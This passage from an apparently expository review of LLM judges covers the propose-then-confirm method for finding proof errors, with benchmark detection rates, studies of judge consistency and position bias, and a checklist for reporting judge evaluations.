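Nie and colleagues got much better results by splitting the judge's work into two tasks. First, a model looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, always with access to the full text. This search is meant to miss as few errors as possible, so it also reports many that are false or trivial. The model then checks each reported error separately 16 times, each time classifying it as not real, minor or substantial. The method rejects a solution if at least one reported error gets enough "substantial" votes.

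The table shows detection rates with the false alarm rate limited to 5%. The last row uses a confirming model that the researchers trained on labelled complaints.

| Judge and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, 16 votes on the whole solution | 58% | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini, propose then confirm | 83% | 86% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes on the whole solution | 38% | 69% | 36% |
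| gpt-oss-120b, propose then confirm | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with trained confirmer | 90% | 83% | 62% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the split reduced the number of invalid solutions experts would have to read by 52% on Putnam100, 50% on Hard2Verify and 34% on FirstProof-Eval. Nie and colleagues report average reductions of 46% without training and 57% with it.

When each method could use about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution on Putnam100, voting detected 41% of invalid solutions, the split method 86%, and the version with the trained confirmer 95%, so extra computing doesn't explain the gain. A likelier explanation is that checking one specific complaint is easier than searching a whole proof for errors. On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b's area under the ROC curve was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for single complaints. GPT-6 Astra supplied the labels treated as correct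 for the complaints, so the 0.90 partly measures agreement with another model.

A judge might separate valid from invalid solutions in Putnam100 partly by style, because the valid ones were official solutions and language models wrote the invalid ones. Hard2Verify doesn't have this problem, because the same three models wrote both the valid and invalid solutions. Even there, gpt-oss-120b improved from 69% to 85%.

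The researchers also chose each threshold on the solutions they used for testing, which nobody can do in practice. So they ran another test, setting the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. With a 5% target, the split method detected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and wrongly rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting had no usable threshold at this target because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 rejections out of 16. With a 10% target, the split method detected 47 invalid solutions and voting detected 17.

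Even in this test, the false alarm rate is uncertain. Two errors in 50 valid solutions are consistent with a true rate from 1% to 13%, so a user who needs to be confident that the rate is at most 5% would have to test many more.

Solutions labelled valid can also be wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and found that 5 of its 42 "valid" solutions were invalid, as a human expert confirmed. One relied on a theorem that doesn't exist. Some of the six false alarms that Pandit and colleagues counted against GPT-5 on this set may therefore have been correct rejections.

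Using stronger models, the method also found mistakes outside benchmarks, in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers checked. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main results still held after the corrections.

### Consistent judges can be consistently wrong

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 to see whether a judge that gives the same verdict every time is trustworthy. The judges mostly chose the better of two answers, and the researchers checked whether they made the same choice when asked again and whether they favoured an answer because of its position.

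Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, with a repeat-test score of 0.992 out of 1, but also the most biased by position. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half of the time, but Qwen chose one position 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 on consistency and chose one position about 62% of the time.

Norman and colleagues also warn against using raw agreement with people as the main score. They prefer Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ospanov and colleagues used a weighted version of kappa for olympiad grades.

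On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, a judge that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. The kappas of all 21 judges fell between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, but ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench.

Their minimum protocol for testing a judge has five steps:

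1. Report kappa, or a similar score that allows for chance, next to raw agreement.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the test at least three times at temperature zero, without reusing stored replies.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If the judge's consistency is above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

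The researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it, so those models might do better in normal use. The protocol also needs some changes for judges of reasoning. A judge that reads one chain at a time can't have a position bias, but it can be perfectly consistent while rejecting nearly every chain, so the equivalent safeguard is to measure its false alarm rate on valid chains. Kappa also changes with the share of valid chains, so the two error rates are more useful to someone with a different mix of valid and invalid chains.

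### A reporting checklist

- **The exact version and prompt.** A report should give the judge's snapshot, full prompt, reasoning budget and the rule for extracting verdicts. ChatGPT's average score for the same eight outputs went from 0 to 10 out of 10 when only the judging set-up changed.

- **Both error rates, with counts.** DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest detection rate of the physics judges only because it rejected nearly everything. Counts show how much evidence there is, as with the research-level test that had only three sound proofs. Researchers who correct a score should also publish the raw acceptance rate and say which generators' chains they used to measure the error rates.

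- **Matched valid controls.** The valid chains should come from the same generators and similar problems as the invalid ones. If a model writes the planted errors, it should also reword some sound steps, a control that Mittal and Arike's test lacked.

- **An answer-blind condition.** The correct answer helped judges of physics solutions to reject wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped them find errors behind right ones. Results for the two groups should therefore appear separately.

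- **Results by generator and domain.** Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate was 51 points higher for one generator than for another, and o3-mini judged surgery much better than law. An average over such different cases doesn't predict the error rate in any of them.

- **A fixed labelled set to rerun on each new judge.** A rerun on proposals of known quality would have caught the failure of Mistral-Small 3.2, which gave nearly all research proposals the same score. The set needs enough valid and invalid chains to measure each error rate separately, and fresh chains whenever the generator changes.
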